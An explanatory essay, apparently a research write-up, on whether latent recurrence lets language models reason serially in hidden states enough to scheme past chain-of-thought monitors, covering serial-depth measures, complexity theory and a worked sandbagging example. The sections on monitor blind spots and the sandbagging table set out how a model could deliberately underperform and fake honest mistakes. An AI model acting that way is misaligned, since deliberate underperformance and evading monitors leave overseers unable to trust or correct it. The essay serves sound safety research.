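# Whether latent recurrence gives AI models enough hidden serial reasoning to scheme undetected

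## The argument that long deceptive planning must be written down

An AI language model with latent recurrence feeds its internal results back through itself before it writes anything. This matters to AI safety because one of the more hopeful arguments for catching a deceptive AI assumes that models have little or no latent recurrence. The most capable models work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning, which people or other AI systems can read. If a model has to write down its plan for a long deception, a reader has a chance of catching it, but the reader may see nothing wrong if the model can do the planning internally. Which of these is the case depends on how many steps of reasoning a deception takes and how many of them a model can perform without writing them down.

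### How a language model computes and what it writes

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading models are *transformers*, a design from 2017. A transformer is a stack of *layers*, each a block of arithmetic tuned by training. A token enters the bottom layer as a list of numbers. Each layer revises the list and passes it up, and the model uses the top layer's output to pick the next token. The lists passed between layers are the model's *hidden states*. Each contains thousands of numbers, and nobody can read them the way they would read a sentence. One trip through the stack is a *forward pass*. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a modern frontier model has around 100 layers.

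The new token then joins the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Developers use this by training models to write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought* or CoT, before they answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the notes a person makes while solving a hard maths problem. The model does the first step, writes down the intermediate result, and uses it as input for the next step.

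Developers usually reward a model's final answer and leave its written reasoning alone, so the reasoning is under less pressure to look good. It may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intent to misbehave, which makes it useful for oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, makes this argument.

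A chain-of-thought (CoT) *monitor* automatically reads a model's reasoning text, often together with a log of its actions, and flags anything that looks harmful so that someone can block or investigate it. The monitor is typically another frontier AI, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) says monitors look for models that exploit flaws in a task's scoring, commit sabotage, obey malicious instructions planted in data, or deliberately underperform on tests. Such behavior has sometimes been easy to spot because models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" first. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors with access to the reasoning can do far better than those that see only actions and outputs. *CoT monitorability*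 is how well a reader of the reasoning text can tell what a model is doing and why.

### What "undetected" means here

An AI is *scheming* when it secretly pursues goals its developers do not want while appearing to comply. For example, a model might have a goal that its developers would train away if they knew of it. The model could work out that they will look for such goals during testing, behave well until the tests are over, and then act on the goal.

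Here, "undetected" means that the deceptive reasoning never appears in text. This excludes cases where the model writes out its scheme and the monitor overlooks it, which a better monitor might fix. No monitor that reads only the text can catch a scheme that was never written out, though someone may still notice the harmful act itself or find traces of the plan in the model's hidden states.

### Why a result cannot get back down the stack

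A language model's computation can be drawn as a grid, with a column for each token of text, in the order the tokens are read or written, and a row for each layer, starting with the first at the bottom. Each cell holds a hidden state. Information moves up a column as each layer's output becomes the next layer's input. It also moves right through *attention*, an operation that lets a layer use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens. Within the grid, information never moves from a higher layer to a lower one.

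Suppose the model has four layers, and at the fifth token its third layer computes a useful fact, such as that the supervisor is away on Friday. The fourth layer can use that fact at this token and every later one, but the first three layers cannot. If the model needs to put the fact through those layers again, to work out what Friday makes possible, the result must go to the top of the stack, come out as a written token, and enter at the bottom of the next column. Korbak and Balesni's paper has a diagram of this kind, with two marked cells between which information can pass only through the chain of thought.

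Hidden results travel rightward freely, and a model reading a long document computes an enormous amount without writing a word. But most of that work happens in parallel. The birthdays of five hundred people can be looked up all at once, for example, because no lookup has to wait for another. In a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, five hundred searchers are no faster than one. Steps like these, which cannot start until an earlier one has finished, are called *serial steps*. A path through the grid that never goes down can climb no more layers than the stack has, so more text to read does not allow a longer chain of serial steps.

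Astral Codex Ten offers a round-number illustration. If an evil plot takes 1,000 layers' worth of processing and the model has 100 layers, the model has to stop and write down where it has got to, one-tenth of the plot at a time. A single token will not carry much of a plot, either. One model configuration in Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token can convey at most about 17 bits, whereas a hidden state in the same model is 2,048 numbers long. A half-finished plan would normally take a good deal of writing, which is what a monitor needs. (The paper's main business is to turn the picture into a number, the *opaque serial depth*: the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two readable points.)

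### The four premises

Korbak and Balesni's group put the idea under the heading "Thinking Out Loud is Necessary for Hard Tasks". For sufficiently difficult tasks, they argue, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand what it writes there. Applied to scheming, the argument needs four premises:

1. Useful scheming takes many dependent steps of reasoning.
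2. A model of fixed depth can take only a few such steps unwritten.
3. The rest must therefore pass through the chain of thought.
4. People, or monitors working for them, can read the chain of thought.

If all four premises hold, a schemer has to leave evidence. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, accepts that standard architectures cannot reason at length without writing the reasoning down. It recommends that developers, other things being equal, prefer architectures with that property until methods for reading hidden states offer similar insight. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what a developer would need to establish to rely on the argument in a safety case, a structured demonstration that a system is safe enough to use. One requirement is that the developer's models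 cannot cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone.

Latent recurrence challenges premise 2 because it increases the amount of reasoning a model can do before the next readable token. It doesn't change how much reasoning a scheme requires. A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times before each token, which makes every column of the grid taller. According to Hashim, OpenAI reportedly used this design for GPT-6 Astra. *Latent feedback* passes a hidden state from one token position into the lower layers at the next, which adds the downward arrow that the grid lacked.

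Premise 2 can also weaken without recurrence. A developer could add more layers, and Astral Codex Ten points out that looping a few layers is no worse for oversight than adding the same number of real ones. Models can also reason better with the layers they have. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that base models which predict text better also reason better when they must answer immediately, without written reasoning. Some architectural changes also improved this unwritten reasoning. So the number of reasoning steps a model can take without writing them down would probably keep rising even if every developer gave up recurrence.

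The other premises can fail while the architecture stays exactly as it is. The claim that useful scheming takes many steps rests mostly on plausibility. Stealing one's own weights or sabotaging a research project without getting caught does look like the sort of thing that needs planning, and Korbak and colleagues think it likely that many of the worst harms are like this. They also call it an open question. As people hand AI systems more high-stakes work, some harmful acts will need hardly any thought: an agent that already controls a company's payments does not need a plan to misdirect one. (The same premise supports a separate argument, from a "speed prior", that training which favours short computations would tend not to produce schemers at all.)

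Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2 alone. It also requires that the model have no other unreadable place to keep intermediate results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a model with a persistent memory made of hidden states, which it can read, process further and write back to across many queries. In such a model, the number of hidden steps behind a stored item has no fixed limit. Premise 3 also requires that the written text include the incriminating part of the computation. The depth limit forces *some* of a long computation into writing, but it doesn't determine which part. A model planning a burglary might write pages about train times and opening hours, all of them necessary to the plan, and take the few steps that connect them to the burglary in its hidden states. Korbak and colleagues concede this possibility. It seems to me the weakest point in the argument as applied to ordinary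 transformers, because the model would need no extra depth, only a scheme whose incriminating steps are short and separable from the rest.

Premise 4, that someone can read the text, depends on how training shapes a model's language. Models learn from human writing and so tend to use words as humans do, but heavy reinforcement learning could pull their reasoning away from legible English. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore measure legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that matters). OpenAI has described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this may not last. Wang and Low's study adds a reason for concern, because it suggests that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data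 can both increase a model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains.

Even legible text can mislead the monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI does not give the number of records or a cause in its system card, but AISI suggests that models from one family may share blind spots. This single comparison shows that more text does not always improve detection, though it does not overturn OpenAI's earlier finding that reasoning text helps.

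### Reasoning text that does work and text that comes along

A chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is stronger evidence of safety if the model needed to write it to do the task. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud from the *propensity* to do so. When a model fails a task unless it writes its reasoning down, the text is part of the computation. But models also tend to write out reasoning on some tasks they could do without it. A monitor may well catch misbehaviour in this optional text, but finding none is poor evidence of safety, since the real reasoning may have taken place in the hidden states.

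The distinction explains much of the disagreement over whether chains of thought are "faithful", meaning that they reflect how a model reached its answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic added hints to test questions and checked how often models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. However, a model needs almost no reasoning to use a hint that simply gives the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) also argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a model that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily reasoning unfaithfully, because the hint may still shape the steps it writes.

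METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, tested the distinction directly in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models maths problems that they could not solve, each with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that took several steps to decode. For each clue, METR also estimated the probability that the model gave the right solution when it had to respond without written reasoning. If that probability was 1% or less, METR counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

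METR found three runs, out of 21,272 with clues of that kind, in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. But models often didn't mention easy clues. A separate detector, which was given the problem and the model's output but not the clue, identified 99.3% of cases of clue use and correctly classified 96.2% of honest solutions.

This is good evidence that necessary reasoning shows up in the text, though the standard was lenient because a model passed if it laid out the steps, even if it never admitted to having a clue. When METR checked only whether models mentioned the clue, they were unreliable on the hard clues too. Decoding a clue is also a stand-in for scheming, and the models had no goal of their own to protect, although the results held up under modest efforts to prompt them into hiding their reasoning. Most importantly, METR sorted clues into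 easy and hard by what 2025 models could do without writing out their reasoning. A model that can take more steps before each token would find some of the hard clues easy, and on easy clues the text is unnecessary and models often leave the clue out.

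## The serial limit of a fixed-depth model and how it is counted

Circuit complexity theory gives a precise way to state the claim that a transformer can take only a limited number of dependent steps between tokens. A *circuit* is a diagram of a computation, made up of *gates*, which each take in some values and output one, and wires, which carry values from gate to gate without forming loops. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. If every gate works as soon as its inputs arrive, the depth is the time the computation takes, however many gates there are.

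Adding eight numbers with gates that add two at a time takes seven gates in any arrangement. If a running total passes through them one after another, the depth is seven. If four gates add the numbers in pairs, two more add those sums in pairs, and the last adds the two results, the depth is three. Because a circuit can be deeper than its problem requires, theorists define the depth of a problem by the shallowest circuit that solves it. They also have to cap the circuit's size, because a gigantic circuit could store the answer to every possible input and look it up. The usual cap is *polynomial* size, which means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.

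### Where a fixed stack of layers falls

Three classes of problems matter for transformers, all defined by circuits whose size is polynomial in the input length n. AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at constant depth, meaning a depth that doesn't grow with n. TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. These let constant-depth circuits count and multiply. NC¹ limits each gate to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of n, so doubling the input length adds a fixed number of levels.

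A transformer with a fixed number of layers belongs to the constant-depth classes. Each layer does sums, products and comparisons, and circuits with majority gates can do all of these at constant depth over an input of any length. Adding layers makes the circuit deeper, but its depth still doesn't grow with the length of the input. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved in 2022 that transformers with a simplified form of attention fall within TC⁰. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a model can solve only problems in the smaller class AC⁰ if every number inside it has a fixed number of bits.

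One problem thought to lie outside TC⁰ is working out where five cups on a table end up after a long list of moves, each of which rearranges them. A circuit of logarithmic depth can solve it by merging neighbouring moves into one, then merging the merged moves, as in the tree of sums, but nobody knows how to solve it at constant depth. The problem is as hard as any in NC¹, so if a fixed-depth transformer could solve it for lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

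Theorists generally believe that the two classes differ, but they have no proof. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) acknowledges this and bases its own hardness result on the assumption that they differ. A proof doesn't look near. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), finding any explicit function that TC⁰ circuits cannot compute remains a central open problem, and strong bounds are missing even for majority-type circuits only three gates deep. Theorists know even less about circuits with no limit on depth. Chukhin (2026) points out in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that nobody has shown that any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, needs more than a linear number of gates.

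AC⁰ is the exception because its limit is proven. Theorists showed in the 1980s that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with constant depth h needs at least 2^Ω(N^(1/(h−1))) gates to tell whether the number of 1s among N bits is odd or even, and this number grows faster than any polynomial in N. The limit that Li and colleagues found for fixed-precision transformers therefore does not depend on a conjecture. The limit for models with more precise numbers does, and wide belief in a conjecture is now slightly weaker evidence than it was. Chukhin recounts that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and its strong version, which researchers had used for decades to argue that other problems are hard. Those hypotheses concerned the time needed to solve logic puzzles, and refuting them has no known bearing on TC⁰ and NC¹.

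For a safety argument, the unproved conjecture is probably a smaller problem than the fact that these theorems are asymptotic. They describe what happens as inputs grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, but real inputs are finite. A realistic context length is 131,072 tokens, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 17. A 60-layer model has more than three layers for each of those 17 levels, so a method that needs logarithmic depth could fit inside one forward pass, even though the theorems rule it out as inputs grow without limit. A developer can use the theory to identify the kinds of task on which a fixed stack must eventually fail, but not to calculate how many steps a given model can take on a given prompt.

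### What writing and looping add

Li and colleagues also proved that a constant-depth transformer that writes T tokens of chain of thought can solve any problem that a circuit of *size* T can solve. In the proof, the model evaluates one gate per token, reading the gate's inputs from the text it has already written and then writing down the result. Each written token starts a new pass through the layers, so the number of layers doesn't limit the circuit's depth. In experiments, small transformers were much more accurate at composing permutations (the cup puzzle), repeated squaring and evaluating circuits when they wrote out their steps. The gain was largest for models with few layers. These results are the main theoretical basis for the claim that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning.

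Looping gives a model some of the same power without the text. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal let a transformer's depth grow with the logarithm of the input length n, which a looped transformer can achieve by running its repeated layers more times on longer inputs. That small growth is enough for tracking cups and for deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. If the standard conjectures hold, a fixed stack can do neither on inputs of every length. They also found that adding depth is a more efficient way to get these abilities than adding width or written steps. A companion paper by the same researchers shows that looped transformers can solve the whole class NC, which contains the problems that parallel computers can solve quickly, if the input also has enough blank filler tokens and the loop count may grow as a power of log n.

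Some problems appear to be beyond even that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. An ordinary computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, but no low-depth circuit can do so for every instance unless another widely held conjecture is false. They suggest this means a network of limited depth would struggle to plan much within one pass. The result doesn't establish that, because it concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, and a scheming model would need only a decent plan in an easy one.

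Saunshi and colleagues proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) that a looped transformer can simulate T steps of chain of thought with T loops. They also trained models on addition, following chains of references and simple maths problems. A few layers looped many times nearly matched an ordinary model with the same total number of layers, and did far better than the same few layers run once. In the proof's construction, each loop replaces one written token, so four loops replace about four tokens of reasoning, whereas reasoning models routinely write thousands.

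### Following a pointer 64 times

Extra searchers can help with a treasure hunt, even though it seems purely serial, if all the clues are already in the model's input text.

Suppose a document lists 1,000 lockers, each holding a note with the number of another locker, and we want to know where 64 hops from locker 17 lead. One person reading the notes in order needs 64 rounds. Now suppose each locker has a clerk. The note at locker 17 points to 402, so the clerk at 17 asks the clerk at 402 where the note there points, hears "88", and changes the note at 17 to 88. All the clerks do this at the same time, so every note now points two hops ahead. They repeat the exchange with the new notes, which then point four hops ahead, and after six rounds each note points 2⁶ = 64 hops ahead. The clerks make 6,000 lookups instead of 64, but they finish in less than a tenth of the rounds. Computer scientists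 call this repeated squaring, or pointer doubling.

Transformers can do many computations in parallel, because each layer works on all the tokens at once. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* studies a task of this kind and proves that a depth of order log k is necessary and sufficient for a transformer of reasonable size to follow k hops. The proof that this depth is necessary assumes another conjecture, about how fast networked computers can tell one long loop from two shorter ones. Transformers trained on the task showed the same threshold, and the method they learned resembled the one in the proof.

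Doubling works on lockers because a note recording 64 hops can be as short as a note recording one. Many processes don't compress like this. One example is putting a long message through a cryptographic hash, a function designed to scramble its input, at every step. Nobody has published a brief description of what 64 such steps do, and the only known method is to carry out all 64. Planning presumably mixes both kinds of step, in proportions that nobody has measured. For monitoring, this means that a step count taken from a person's written plan, or from a model's chain of thought, can overstate the depth the task requires, perhaps by a lot.

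### Opaque serial depth

To find out how much a particular model could do between tokens, someone has to count. Counting layers is the obvious way, but developers differ about what a layer is, and one layer can contain more dependent arithmetic than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore count gates. They permit two kinds. One combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. The other applies a reasonably well-behaved function to a single number. Each adds 1 to the depth. The depth of a neural network is then

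Depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits of polynomial size that compute f, of the length of the longest path,

where f is the function that the network computes and "polynomial" refers to its number of parameters. Because the definition depends on what the network computes and not on how its programmers wrote it, nobody can lower the figure by relabelling layers.

Opaque serial depth is the greatest serial depth between one set of interpretable points in the computation and the next. The user of the method chooses which points count as *interpretable* to a reader, but the model's input and final output always do. In a normal transformer, every token the model writes also counts, so its opaque serial depth equals the depth of one forward pass at full context length, however much it writes.

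Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. But the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own program is such a circuit. The algorithm starts at an interpretable point and follows every branch of the computation until it reaches another interpretable point, adding up the depth of each operation along the way. The largest total for any branch is the bound. An operation that combines many numbers, such as a long sum, counts as a tree of pairwise operations, so combining n inputs adds log₂ n to the depth, rounded up to a whole number.

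The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that takes one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four neurons each, and puts out one number:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero. That adds 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four values by their weights (1), sums the four products in a tree (2), and replaces a negative result with zero (1). That adds 4.
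- The output multiplies four values by their weights (1) and sums them (2), which adds 3.

The total is 9. If both hidden layers had 4,096 neurons instead of four, each of the two sums would take 12 levels instead of two, and the total would be 29. Making the layers about a thousand times wider only roughly triples the depth, because the measure counts serial steps and most of the added work is parallel.

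Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same rules by hand to Google's open Gemma 3 models, each at its maximum context length.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

That comes to between 170 and 190 per layer. In the smallest model, attention in 22 of the 26 layers reaches back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. Attention accounts for 71 of that, and the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, for 28. Another 68 comes from four rounds of normalisation, which only rescale the hidden state to keep its numbers in a workable range, and the last 2 come from additions. So a depth of 4,490 doesn't mean 4,490 steps of what a person would recognise as reasoning. Text length has little effect on the total.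 The full formula for this model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the context adds only 8.

The team also released a program that computes a bound from a model's code in seconds, where the hand calculation can take hours. The program misses some shortcuts, and its bound for Gemma 3 is about 28% too high. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, the program gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers conclude that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and a context of only 512 tokens.

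### How the count grows in other architectures

Formulas for whole families of models show the effect of recurrence more clearly than figures for individual models. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width (how many numbers a hidden state contains), T the number of tokens and T_cot the number of reasoning steps. O(...) means "at most proportional to this, ignoring constant factors". The directions refer to the grid with tokens as columns and layers as rows.

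| Architecture | Where a hidden path can go | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Up, jumping right as it climbs | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | Up, and right one token at a time | O((L + T) log D) |
| Continuous chain of thought | Up, right and back down | O(L · T_cot · (log T + log D)) |
| Persistent opaque memory | As above, and from one query to the next | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

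A hidden path through a transformer has at most L steps, one per layer, however long the text is. A classic recurrent network updates its hidden state one token at a time, and each update depends on the previous one, so its longest path can include T steps across the tokens as well as L steps up through the layers. For 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the expressions in the table give 1,800 for the transformer and about 1.7 million for the recurrent network, ignoring constant factors.

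A continuous chain of thought feeds hidden vectors back in place of written tokens, so the path returns to the bottom of the stack at every reasoning step, which multiplies L by T_cot. If a model has opaque memory, a developer could bound the path's length by counting how often the model writes to that memory, but Brown-Cohen et al. expect the bound to be too high to be reassuring.

A recurrent network doesn't always belong in the second row. Mamba, a popular alternative to attention, normally carries a hidden state from token to token, but the form of its updates lets a computer combine them in a tree, as with the sums and the lockers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore rates Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. Recurrence adds a lot of depth only when its steps can't be rearranged to run in parallel.

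### Redwood Research's version

Google DeepMind's definition lets whoever applies it decide what to mark as interpretable, which is the most consequential choice in the definition. Redwood Research proposes a fixed rule instead, partly so that companies could disclose comparable figures. Redwood calls its measure NLS depth, after the "natural-language-rooted" points that separate one stretch of hidden computation from the next.

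A point in the computation counts as readable under this rule if it meets three conditions. First, pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, which can be code or images as well as prose. Second, its outputs must all come from the vocabulary that pretraining gave meaning to, not hidden vectors or newly invented symbols. Third, nobody may have altered the model so that it treats those tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its own hidden states. Redwood adds a fourth condition that it thinks the others already imply: training must not *backpropagate* through the point. Backpropagation calculates how to adjust each number inside a network to improve the final result. If it passed through the tokens, it could reshape them into whatever is most useful for the next step, regardless of what they mean to people.

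Redwood also counts gates differently. It assigns a depth of 1 to any operation that turns two 32-bit values into one 32-bit value, and it allows a circuit at most 10²⁶ gates. Its researchers can therefore pack two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers into one value, merge consecutive operations into one gate, and do most of the normalisation alongside other arithmetic. Each of the 22 short-range layers of Gemma 3 1B then has a depth of 73, and each of the four full-range layers has a depth of 79. Adding 32 for choosing the output token gives 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Google DeepMind calculated for the same model. A depth figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the counting rules. Redwood suggests that companies with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

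For a standard transformer Redwood offers an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

The width appears four times because each layer performs four long sums in sequence, and the length of each sum depends on the width. The length of the text appears because attention sums over all earlier tokens. The 17 covers shorter operations in a model whose parts have typical proportions. For Gemma 3 1B the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count.

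Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷). Each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so one forward pass has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. If a developer runs the whole stack four times before each token, the depth is 20,640. If only 20 of the 60 layers run four times, a token passes through 120 layers, for a depth of 10,320. If the model takes 1,000 latent steps, each feeding a hidden state back to the bottom of the stack, the depth is 5.16 million. Writing ordinary tokens alongside those latent steps wouldn't lower that figure, because the hidden path would still bypass them.

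Redwood found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token. At the recent growth rate of training compute, depth would increase by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Two loops of the full stack therefore add as much depth as several years of ordinary scaling. Four loops would make the 60-layer model somewhat deeper than the deepest open model, and 1,000 latent steps would make it about 300 times as deep as that model.

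### Disagreements about what is readable

Factors this large depend entirely on which points count as readable, and the two groups don't always agree on that. In one experimental technique, the model feeds back a blend of all the likely tokens at each step, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still treat these steps as interpretable, because the blend consists of ordinary tokens, the training is unchanged, and other researchers found that only a few of the blended tokens matter in practice. Redwood considers the steps opaque because pretraining didn't include such blends. If the 60-layer model took 1,000 such steps, its depth would be 5,160 on the first view and 5.16 million on the second.

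Redwood's rule is also lenient about legibility. A chain of thought that reinforcement learning has turned into gibberish still counts as readable, provided that the tokens came from pretraining and nobody rewired the model to use them as something else. Redwood accepts this because it wants a figure that a company can work out before training, when nobody can know how legible the reasoning will be. A low NLS depth therefore supports only the claim that reasoning must pass through tokens, not that a monitor can follow them.

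The gate count can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, scores unusually high because each of its 61 layers twice runs a repetitive normalisation procedure with a depth of about 100, which adds about 12,200 in total. But each run handles just 16 numbers and uses nothing the model learned in training, so the procedure could not be used for hidden planning, and Redwood calls the high score a flaw in its own definition. Redwood is less sure about Kimi-K3, another open model, which gets its extra depth from a form of attention that carries a state from token to token. That state is part of the model's thinking, so Redwood considers the depth a modest concern, though probably less of one than the same depth from additional layers. It suggests that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

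### Where to draw the line

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, had proposed a simpler count before either of these. Roger's post *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts* counts only "heavy" operations such as matrix multiplications, two for each attention block and two for each feed-forward block. A forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has about 400 of them. Roger counts an AI as having "text bottlenecks" if every path of more than 100,000 such operations passes through a format made up mostly of words or word pieces that at least some people can understand.

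Roger's figures are compatible with Redwood's once they are converted to the same units. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens, so Redwood's formula gives it a depth of 96 × 84 = 8,064, about 20 times Roger's count. The threshold of 100,000 in Roger's units is therefore roughly 2 million in Redwood's. In Roger's units, the 60-layer model uses 240 operations for one pass, 960 for four loops and 240,000 for 1,000 latent steps, so only the latent steps exceed the threshold. A developer could run the entire stack more than 400 times per token and stay below it.

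*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes an objection to so generous a threshold from Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher. Irving had been asking specialists in circuit complexity how a limit on depth is useful, and they had so far told him that it helps only if it is very low. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound" and compares relying on it to announcing that one monitors the chain of thought without giving the error rate. The post takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already exceed a hundred serial operations.

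The lockers show why the specialists might think so. Six rounds of doubling cover 64 hops, and 20 rounds cover more than a million. For any reasoning that a model can shorten in this way, a limit of several hundred layers rules out practically nothing, and lowering it from 400 to 200 would make no difference. The limit matters only for reasoning that can't be shortened this way, where a model with half the layers can take only about half the steps. Roger's threshold was meant to settle a forecasting question about what future AI systems would look like, not to suggest that 99,999 hidden operations are safe. It works well enough for separating today's models from ones that think in hidden states for minutes.

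### Capacity and use

These figures are upper bounds set by the architecture, and a trained model may use much less. In the toy experiments of *Testing which LLM architectures can do hidden serial reasoning*, a transformer needed three more layers for each additional serial step it learned to take. At that rate, 60 layers would give 20 steps. But training can teach a model to fit more of its former chain of thought into one pass, which would improve its hidden reasoning without changing its depth figure.

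*Recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks with many dependent steps and no written reasoning, and concluded that the depth of the computation is a poor guide to serial ability. A later update to the post weakens that evidence, because Astra could predict the results of some long but simple tests using statistical tricks, without working through every step.

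The safety argument depends on both the serial depth a model can hide and the depth that scheming requires, so even a perfect measurement of the first is not enough. Methods from Brown-Cohen's group and Redwood let anyone with the architecture bound the hidden depth in an afternoon. Complexity theory has no comparable method for bounding the depth that scheming requires. Theorists cannot yet prove that tracking five shuffled cups needs more than constant depth in a circuit with majority gates, and nobody has mathematically defined deceiving a developer in a way that would allow such a proof. Any estimate of how much serial reasoning scheming takes has to come from examining what schemers would need to work out.

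## How much serial reasoning scheming would take

Nobody has measured how many serial steps any act of scheming requires. Much depends on how many of those steps a schemer would have to work out on the spot.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides a schemer's extra reasoning into three tasks. The schemer has to decide to play along in training because that serves its goal later. It has to keep checking whether the moment has come to escape or take over, without falling for fake opportunities that humans set up as traps. And if it wants to do damage while still under human control, for instance by planting flaws in code or holding back on safety research, it has to do so without getting caught. Carlsmith thinks the decision to play along is probably easy, choosing the moment is harder, and early sabotage is harder still, at least for models only somewhat better than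 humans.

Each job breaks down into smaller inferences. The model has to identify its situation, link its present behaviour to the later goal, choose an action, and keep its visible output consistent with the cover story.

### Failing a test on purpose

Suppose a developer gives its model 50 multiple-choice questions about breaking into computer networks, and puts tighter controls on any model that gets more than 30 right. This model could get 45, but the controls would obstruct a long-term goal it has, so it aims for about 25, a tactic researchers call *sandbagging*.

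| Inference | What the model could recall or do by habit | What it might have to work out afresh |
|---|---|---|
| This is a test of dangerous abilities | Test questions have a familiar look | Whether an odd prompt is a test, a trap or real work |
| A high score brings controls, and controls obstruct the goal | The conclusion is the same every time, so "score low on these" can be a stored rule | What this developer does with the results, if its policy is new |
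| These are the questions to miss | A fixed rule, such as missing the hardest ones | How many misses would fit the scores the developer already has |
| This wrong answer looks like an honest mistake | Common mistakes, which are plentiful in the text that models learn from | False working that holds together, and an explanation if someone asks for one |

On a familiar test, the model needs only the middle column. Some of the inferences can also happen in parallel. The model can recognise the test, recall its rule and decide to miss question 17 while it is still solving it, because none of that depends on the answer. Only choosing a wrong option has to wait until the model has found the right one, since otherwise it might pick the right one by accident. So the deception adds four or five inferences but may lengthen the longest chain by only one or two steps.

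Now suppose the developer has the model's results from an earlier test, hides ten of the questions among ordinary customer requests, and later asks the model to explain its errors. The model has to guess which requests are tests, estimate the level of ability its earlier results imply, choose errors that a model of that ability would make, and later give reasons for them that fit both sets of results. Much of this does have to happen in order, and a stored rule is unlikely to cover the combination.

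### The case that scheming takes many steps

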